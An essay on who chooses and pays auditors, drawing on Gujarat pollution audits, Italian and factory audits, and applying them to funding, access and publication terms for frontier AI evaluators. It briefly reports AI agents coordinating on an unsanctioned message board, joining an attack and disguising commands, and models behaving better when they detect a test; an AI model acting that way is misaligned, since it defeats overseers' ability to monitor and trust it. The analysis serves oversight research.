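The legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, low enough to comply without standing out, and 7% above it. Backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, perhaps because reporting a default figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring properly.

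Duflo and colleagues then compared audits with backchecks for all eight main pollutants. The percentages for all pollutants below follow from their estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
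| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| All readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the control group, backchecks found violations in 44.3% of readings and auditors reported them in 15.5%, so about 65% of violations went unreported. In the treatment group, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, so about 14% went unreported. These are net figures, which would understate the missed violations if auditors also reported some that did not exist.

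In 2010, 36% of control plants and 30% of treatment plants filed no audit report. If their readings broke the limits as often as those of other plants, the regulator received reports of only about 22% of all violations in the control group, compared with about 60% in the treatment group. The control group's figure may be too high, because Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in that group avoided submitting audits.

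Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. These firms evidently knew how to find violations, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports. When a firm never took a sample, though, it missed the harm at the coverage stage, before there was anything to recognise or report. A plant that can choose a very cheap auditor can cause this kind of miss without asking anyone to lie.

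Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their pollution controls only on that day, much as an AI model may behave better when it detects a test. Such preparation could explain part of the gap between audits and unannounced backchecks. It is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because treatment plants, whose auditors were more likely to report what they found, had more reason to clean up for a visit.

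### Pollution and cost

By the final survey, pollution at treatment plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Extreme readings at a few control plants affected the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

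The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, but not enough to comply. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at plants that risked serious penalties, which is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

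In the companion report, Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the audits properly costs about $400 more per plant per year, and that backchecks cost $180. In the main paper, they put the total cost, including pollution-control equipment, at about $1,300 per plant in the treatment group and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The benefit figure is weaker because they based it on what China and Colombia charge polluters, and they concede in the companion report that they cannot rule out that the reform had no net benefit.

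They also tested whether the regulator could get the same result by inspecting plants more often. In an overlapping sample of 961 plants, a random half received an average of 3.1 inspections a year and the others 1.4. The regulator cited the more frequently inspected plants for over twice as many violations, but costly penalties hardly increased. In the preliminary analysis, pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that improving audits works better than adding inspections, but they suggest that finding more violations achieves little if the plants face no consequences.

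### Which part of the reform mattered

Plants in the treatment group received the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the payment source. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would fail alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. Backchecks alone would have the same weakness. If the regulator assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of measurement, auditors would still have a reason to invent readings.

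Random assignment, the fixed fee and the backchecks were effective even before auditors were offered a bonus for accuracy. From the start of the first year, auditors reported pollution levels about 0.22 standard deviations higher at treatment plants than at control plants, although they may have expected the researchers to drop auditors who did poor work. Reported pollution at treatment plants then declined, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while reports from control plants hardly changed.

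The jump suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers introduced the bonus at all treatment plants at once. They also reassigned auditors that year, so a different mix of audit firms could explain part of the change.

There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved accuracy. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms whose client plants had recently had a backcheck reported more accurately at control plants, probably because they realised that backchecks could now happen there too. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the main result, since firms that worked in both groups had the extra income whichever plants they were auditing, but reported accurately mainly at treatment plants.

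*What Does Reputation Buy* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some auditors chosen by the plants they audited were accurate, and that plants with these auditors incurred fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that accurate auditors stay in business by using their reputation to protect selected clients from scrutiny. If so, plants may hire honest auditors when doing so benefits them, and we can infer little from the existence of honest auditors about the plants that avoid them.

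Gujarat later adopted much of the package statewide. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator decides who audits a plant, according to J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* reports that the scheme also includes a predetermined fee and rechecks by experts. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price. India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in how authority is allocated could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

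### Random auditors in Italian towns

Every Italian municipality must have a professional accountant, or a board of three in larger towns, to check its budget. Until 2012, the town council, in which the mayor always has a majority, appointed these auditors. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw from a public list, but did not change the national rules that keep auditors' pay within a narrow range.

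Each town switched to the draw when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between late 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses these dates to compare towns that had already switched with towns that had not, in a sample of 5,603 towns. The draw removed many personal ties between auditors and towns. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Before the reform, 7% of auditors shared a surname with a local politician.

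After the switch, towns' net surpluses rose by about 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, without spending cuts. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, mainly because towns taxed more property rather than raising rates. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, and where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. Both patterns suggest that the power to choose an auditor can weaken an audit even if the auditee has little control over the fee.

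Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found nearly the opposite. Reported surpluses fell after towns received a randomly chosen auditor, and more towns met the official criteria for financial distress. The debt burden did not change. The researchers concluded that the new auditors had made the accounts more truthful, revealing problems that mayors had hidden.

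They tested this explanation with Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many kinds of naturally occurring data begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented figures often follow a different pattern. Nationally, the reform had no effect on how far towns' accounts departed from the law. The accounts moved closer to it only in central and southern Italy, where the fall in reported surpluses was also concentrated. This is some evidence of less falsification there.

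Two differences in method may explain why the studies' results have opposite signs. Vannutelli's measure of the surplus leaves out transfers from other levels of government and interest payments, which Barone and colleagues include. Barone and colleagues also compare reformed towns with towns in self-governing regions that the law did not cover. Vannutelli rejects that comparison because those regions set their own budget rules.

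Vannutelli treats a higher surplus as evidence that independent auditors improved the towns' finances, while Barone and colleagues treat a lower one as evidence that the auditors made the accounts more accurate. Either could be true, because municipal auditors both advise on budgets and check them. Neither study had an independent measurement of what the accounts should have shown, equivalent to Gujarat's backchecks. Similarly, if AI auditors began to report more harms after a change in how they were appointed, they might have become more candid, or the systems might have become worse.

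### Factory audits and who paid for them

Brands that buy from factories abroad often require audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) mentions a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some were trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the certification standard.

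The researchers analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The buyer paid for some audits, and the factory or an intermediary, such as the factory's agent, paid for others. The auditors recorded violations in areas such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety. They reported fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary paid.

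Auditors apparently reported less when the factory paid for the audit, even though they all worked for one company and followed the same procedures. Factories that paid were therefore not simply hiring a more lenient firm. The analysis compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between good and bad factories cannot explain the result. It also controlled for whether the audit was announced and whether it was a narrower follow-up visit.

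This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat in two ways. First, the payer was not assigned at random. Buyers usually decided who would pay, although interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision. Second, there were no backchecks to show whether auditors missed violations when the factory paid or exaggerated them when the buyer paid. A buyer might welcome exaggeration because a long list of violations is a reason to demand a lower price.

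Who paid for the audit was only one of several influences on what auditors reported. Audit teams reported fewer violations if a member had audited the factory before, if they had less experience or training, or if they were all men. Short and colleagues suggest that a returning auditor tends to look again at familiar issues and to see them as the managers do. Changing who pays would not remove these sources of error. Short and colleagues also cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or could sell other services to the companies they audited.

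### How far the results apply to AI

The evidence from Gujarat depends on pollution having a true value and a fixed limit. A particulate reading of 200 exceeds a limit of 150 no matter who takes it. Some AI harms can be checked in almost the same way. If a developer promises that its chatbot will give disallowed answers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a second auditor can examine the same sample and check the first auditor's count. Many other questions, such as whether a chatbot manipulates its users or whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, have no agreed measure or limit. A backcheck on these questions could show that two auditors disagree, but not which one is right.

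Detecting a biased auditor also takes many measurements. Researchers could detect the false reports in Gujarat because they had more than 550 pairs of audit readings and backchecks from the control plants. Many audit readings clustered just below the limit, which was suspicious even before anyone repeated the measurements. A similar cluster of AI test scores just below a developer's own safety limit would be a warning sign, but auditors of the most advanced systems publish too few comparable results to reveal one.

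Backchecks are also less effective when violations are rare. More than 40% of the pollution readings at control plants were violations, so even a small backcheck would include some. But suppose an AI auditor finds ten harms in 1,000 conversations and leaves five out of the report. If a second auditor re-examines a random 200 of those conversations, there is about a 33% chance that the sample will include none of the five omitted harms.

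AI auditing has some advantages over pollution auditing. Smoke disperses, and emissions on the day of a backcheck may differ from those on the day of the audit. A developer can preserve an exact copy of a conversation log or a model version, so that a second auditor examines what the first one saw. A supervisor can also plant known harms in the material, as described earlier for measuring recognition, and adding 50 invented conversations to a log harms nobody. In their companion report, Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They considered this impractical for pollution because it would mean encouraging plants to pollute more.

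Random assignment is harder to adapt to AI audits. The experiment drew on about 40 audit firms, and Italy has more than 150,000 registered accountants who can work as auditors. If only four organisations were qualified to audit an advanced AI system, a random draw would select last year's auditor again 25% of the time. If two of the four had to withdraw because they had sold consulting to the developer, each of the remaining two would have a 50% chance of selection. An auditor would then have a good chance of auditing the same developer again soon, and the developer could guess which auditors to try to win over. The developer still could not reward a lenient auditor with the next audit contract, but it could offer other work.

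An assigned auditor may also know less about the system. In a later summary of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the reform's benefits increased with the auditors' expertise, which suggests a possible trade-off between independence and information. Duflo and colleagues recommend considering assignments longer than one year when an auditor needs a long time to learn about the client. Longer assignments would suit audits of AI developers, whose systems and internal records are complicated, but the factory audits suggest a drawback, since returning auditors reported fewer violations.

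With few auditors, each audit also matters more. A team in Gujarat could make up to 45 visits a year, so if each visit had a 20% chance of a backcheck, the team was almost certain to face at least one. At the same rate, an AI auditor with three clients a year would have a 51% chance of facing none. Repeating a random part of every audit would be safer. Repeating 20% of each audit would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the price of the cheapest level of AI audit described earlier, if the cost is proportional.

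The size of the bias probably differs too. Gujarat's audit firms were small private businesses, and many sold reports for less than the cost of measurement. In the companion report, Duflo and colleagues speculate that misreporting is less severe among the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audit the state's bigger plants, because they care more about their reputations and need the business less. Some AI evaluators, such as METR, resemble those institutions more than the small firms. But AI auditors rely more on judgement, which makes it harder to show that a finding has been softened. The Gujarat results therefore don't establish that developer-paid AI audits omit 65% of violations, or that independent appointment would reduce the figure to 14%. They are better evidence that competent auditors can file false reports on a large scale when the auditee chooses and pays them, even under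 professional rules and the threat of losing their licence.

Better reports may also have less effect on AI developers than they had on plants in Gujarat. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could, and sometimes did, cut off their electricity. If nobody is willing to delay a release or impose a serious penalty, an accurate report may still inform customers and insurers, but the developer has less reason to fix what the auditor found.

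## Who pays AI evaluators now, and what their audits have found

Unlike Gujarat's factories, which bought their audits from small firms that needed the business, AI developers do most of their testing themselves, and some of the outsiders they invite refuse to take a fee. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves an average of about two external evaluations per system card. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

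A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds these outside organisations, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would produce. An evaluator can depend on a donor as much as on a client, and a foundation that campaigns about AI risk might welcome alarming results just as a developer welcomes reassuring ones. The study covers only funding that organisations disclose. It also misses any outside evaluation that a developer chose not to cite in its system card.

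Outsiders matter most for harms that developers seldom look for, because those harms will usually go unexamined otherwise. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on some subjects, including environmental impact.

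### Fees, free computing and donations

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. The compensation can be money, free or subsidised use of OpenAI's models, or both, and it never depends on the result. This rule prevents the crudest kind of bias, in which a developer pays only for favourable findings. However, an auditor on a fixed fee can still soften a finding to win the next contract, which is the motive in the incentive model described earlier.

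METR is one of the organisations that decline payment from AI developers. It says it is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. However, it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, including $400,000 worth to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Free use is a weaker inducement than cash because METR cannot pay salaries with it. But an evaluator that needs several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computing for one investigation would find it hard to continue if developers stopped providing it.

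Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer's offices. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

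Accenture is large enough to survive losing one audit contract, so it should depend less on the fee than a small firm would. The joint business is a greater concern because it gives Accenture more to lose than the audit fee, as consulting did for rating agencies. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

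Taxpayers fund government institutes, so these institutes don't depend on developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues list two among the main evaluators, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, alongside a few private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. But Brundage and colleagues also found that developers' participation in outside assessment was voluntary, so a government institute can still lose access.

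Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers across the field largely control what gets assessed, who does the work and what becomes public, whether they invite evaluators or hire them. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from stronger rules, but the contracts that developers have disclosed support the paper's description.

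### Who decides what becomes public

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors in November 2025. Under one contract, an assessor could publish its work only after OpenAI had reviewed it and approved it in writing. The confidential material included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews such work to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after review.

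According to another excerpt, researchers could publish non-commercial work without approval if the results came from a version that OpenAI had released to the public, and confidentiality ended after two years except for trade secrets. An evaluator who found a dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model could therefore repeat the test after release and publish the result if the behaviour was still there. If OpenAI kept the model for internal use, the evaluator would need approval or have to wait for confidentiality to end.

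METR obtained better terms for its 2026 report on four developers, who received only a courtesy draft a week before publication. But METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This let each company's staff cooperate without fearing a bad ranking, but it may have withheld information that would have helped customers choose between developers.

The same issue became a public dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' October article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. The companies were reportedly worried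 that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

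The account of the negotiations comes from unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted to approve some evaluators' reports. New firms are also likely to need a second contract most, so they would feel pressure to please Anthropic even if it had no right to approve their reports. Anthropic's explanation, that newcomers must first learn how its models work, is a good reason for comments and corrections but a weaker one for a veto.

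Trade secrets complicate even a limited right to redact. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For instance, details of how a company trains its model might both help a competitor and explain why the model cheats. An evaluator who has to remove those details can still state the conclusion, but readers have to take it on trust.

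Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. This is normal practice for security flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But if the later report leaves out the fixed flaws, readers cannot learn how often the company's own checks had failed.

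### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It counts two before autumn 2026: a three-week visit to Anthropic by one METR staff member in March, and the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had planned the second as a single two-day visit, but the fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the third day. If the work had ended on schedule, METR would have had to rely on the incomplete set.

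In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected terms from all four assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

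| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards | Six staff for four months; anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct their training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
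| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, since an evaluator could leave for a rival developer. However, a developer with this power could also exclude people it expected to be difficult, which would partly restore its ability to choose its auditor.

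Critics said the terms fell short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a voluntary first step by credible organisations, but noted that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI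 follows its own safety practices.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Access to training data and unreleased models goes well beyond what most evaluators had a year earlier, but is still much less than an employee has.

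Some of the terms help readers judge what an assessor may have missed. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will know where a harm could be hidden. Most earlier contracts did not let readers learn this. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

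The four agreements also differ in how independent the assessor is. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but its main task is to help improve OpenAI's models, so it probably won't produce the kind of report that METR or Transluce would.

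OpenAI also chose when to begin and which assessors to invite. Charnock and colleagues warn that letting developers decide whether to hold reviews can create selection effects, because developers may be more willing to commission them when they expect favourable findings. That concern fits the start of this programme poorly, because OpenAI began it after a serious public incident. It would apply more to a later decision to renew one assessor's access and let another's lapse.

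### The dismissal of three researchers

In October 2026, while negotiating these contracts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a spokesperson said they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

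Mowshowitz reports that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and that they regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled seeing evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during that last week at the company, and said that no colleague had a good answer when asked why this was necessary after such a public commitment.

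The two sides disagree about the motive, but a message to an evaluator can both break an information policy and be useful to an investigation. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

What the remaining employees believe matters more for audits than who was right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. He is a party to the dispute, but even a modest drop in willingness to talk could matter. Suppose ten employees know of a problem, and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor they meet. An assessor who can talk to all ten has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If only two of them are on the approved list, the chance falls to 36%, and if caution also halves each person's willingness to mention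 it, the chance falls to 19%. An assessor who misses the problem at this coverage stage might never know there was anything to ask about.

### Two laws that require audits

Contract disputes show how harms can be missed, but not how many are. Measuring that requires a second check of the same systems, and New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, offers a rare opportunity for one. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but a fee for the audit does not disqualify an auditor.

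The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The data normally come from the employer or from several employers that use the same tool, but the auditor may use test data if there are too few real cases. Pooled data can hide a problem at one employer. If a tool selects women 0.9 times as often as men across 20 companies, the ratio at any one of them could still be 0.6. The auditor may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as 190 people out of 10,000 applicants. An auditor with no financial tie to the employer would have the same gaps in coverage.

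The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply. The auditor therefore has less reason to falsify the figure than a Gujarat auditor had. But an employer that fears lawsuits or bad publicity has a reason not to publish an audit, or to decide that its software falls outside the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined how well the city was enforcing these rules. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the department had found about 6% of them, and even if only half were real, it had missed most of them.

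This check covered the department's decisions about whether companies obey the law, not the auditors' bias calculations, so it does not give a miss rate for employer-paid audits. The employers did not pay the city's reviewers, who still missed most of what a second public body found. Independence from the auditee's money helps protect the reporting of findings, but reviewers also need to know what to look for and have time to find it.

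Platforms choose and pay the auditors for their yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, which have produced longer and more detailed reports. Sekwenz and colleagues' comparison of 19 reports, described earlier, found large differences between the auditors' methods but did not repeat the auditors' tests on the same records. We therefore cannot tell from it how many violations the auditors missed, or whether they would have reached different conclusions if someone else had paid them.

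The European Commission's investigations could supply part of the missing evidence. A researcher could list the obligations on which an auditor had given a platform a favourable opinion, then count how many the Commission later found the platform had breached during the audited period. The result would be biased towards finding audit failures, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a problem, and the data would take years to accumulate. A random recheck of audited items, as in Gujarat, would give a better estimate from the first year.

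### Counter-examples in both directions

Funding from a developer does not always make an evaluator lenient. Common Sense Media's institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" despite receiving funding from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The rating was based only partly on the disputed test of parental alerts. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* describes a second test, in which the institute used 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis response. The chatbot gave a hotline number in 33% of cases before the teen version appeared and in 23% afterwards.

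The institute also published a result in OpenAI's favour. The share of replies that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI responded that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. The institute evidently did not suppress criticism to protect its grant.

Several features of this case make it hard to generalise from. The institute has other funders, and a grant to an organisation differs from a fee for a particular audit. It tested a product that anyone can use, so another group could have exposed a lenient report within days, and it did not need OpenAI's permission to test or to publish. In the incentive model's terms, it had relatively little to lose by reporting in full and a high chance of exposure if it did not. An evaluator working on an unreleased model inside a developer's offices is in almost the opposite position.

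METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment, but its relationship with developers still influenced the wording of its report. It did publish findings that OpenAI had reasons to dislike. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, for example by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. The public already knew about the attack, so METR could not have left it out.

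One adverse report is only weak evidence that an evaluator is unbiased, because even a seriously biased evaluator will publish many critical reports, especially about blatant harms. Suppose an unbiased evaluator gives a bad rating to 90% of the products that deserve one, while an evaluator biased by its funding does so for 60%. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that an evaluator is biased, and then sees it give a deserved bad rating, should lower that probability only to 40%.

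A wrongly favourable report would be stronger evidence of bias, raising its probability from 50% to 80% on the same figures. But the public rarely learns that a report was wrongly favourable, and when it does, the cause may not be money. The audit may not have covered the problem, or the auditor may have failed to recognise it. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because newspapers cover evaluators that condemn their funders or that approved a product shortly before a disaster, but have no way to cover a finding that an auditor quietly reworded.

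### The missing comparison

No published study has assigned the same AI systems to developer-paid and independently paid auditors and compared what they missed. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, list the effects of evaluator independence among the questions that are hard to study empirically, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened under another arrangement. They instead built a computer simulation of developers, evaluators, customers and regulators. They used it to study whether benchmarks should keep their questions secret, but did not compare auditors by who pays them.

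Comparing the number of harms that paid and unpaid evaluators report would be misleading because the two groups examine different things. An unpaid academic may test a public chatbot for bias, while a paid contractor tests an unreleased model for help with biological weapons. Paid evaluators may also have better access, which could help them find more harms and so hide any leniency. Developers also choose which evaluators to pay, perhaps preferring those whose work already suits them.

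A controlled comparison would randomly assign who pays the auditors and plant known harms in each system, so that the researchers knew what a complete report should contain. Suppose independently paid auditors report 80% of the planted harms and developer-paid auditors report 60%. If the outcomes were statistically independent, a study would need about 80 harms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. It would need more in practice because one auditor's decisions resemble each other. With ten harms per audit and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same audit, each group would need about 154 harms, or 15 to 16 audits.

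About 31 audits is a lot for a field in which a handful of organisations do most of the outside work on the most advanced systems, though it would be few for an industry like Gujarat's textile factories. Having each organisation work under both payment arrangements would reduce the number required. The auditors would also have to believe that their future income depended on the developer, because an evaluator who knew that a research grant guaranteed its budget would have little reason to soften its findings.

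Without such a study, the case that developer payment biases AI audits rests on two kinds of evidence. In other industries, researchers have measured leniency when auditees chose or paid the auditor, most convincingly in Gujarat. AI evaluators also work under conditions that favour leniency, as the incentive model showed. This evidence makes some bias likely in AI audits, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. It also applies to unpaid evaluators who depend on developers for access, not only to paid ones.

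Some harms that an audit's public report will omit can be predicted from the contract alone. Under its agreement, Transluce has access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. If it finds a harm that exists only there, OpenAI and the committee of the Foundation's board will learn of it, but the public report will omit it, even though Transluce takes no fee.

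## Ways to separate the developer from the choice and payment of its auditor

An auditor that takes no fee still depends on the developer if the developer can choose it, dismiss it or end its access. Proposals differ in which of these powers they take from the developer and who receives them, which matters because auditors will want to please whoever assigns their future work. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single way of paying auditors because there is too little evidence to choose between the alternatives. The case for each therefore rests on reasoning about incentives and on experience in other industries.

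### A common fund that assigns auditors

In a levy-funded pool, developers pay into a common fund, and the fund's administrator selects and pays the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this could work for independent verification organisations (IVOs). A law would require developers to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how many models they have, how much the models change and how complex they are to assess. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work, and neither developers nor IVOs would have a role in governing the administrator.

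IVOs would bid for each audit by submitting a plan that named the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they needed. The administrator would first reject bids that fell short on expertise, security or staffing, then compare the costs of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, it could rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the IVO's qualifications. The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as delivery of the evidence. It would not see the findings, and the amount it paid would not depend on how many failures the IVO found.

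The developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with the next contract, which is the main motive in the incentive model described earlier. Only the administrator could drop an auditor, so auditors would want to please the administrator instead. If developers or politicians could restrict its budget, the administrator might come to prefer auditors that cause little trouble. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget and independent accountants to check the fund every year.

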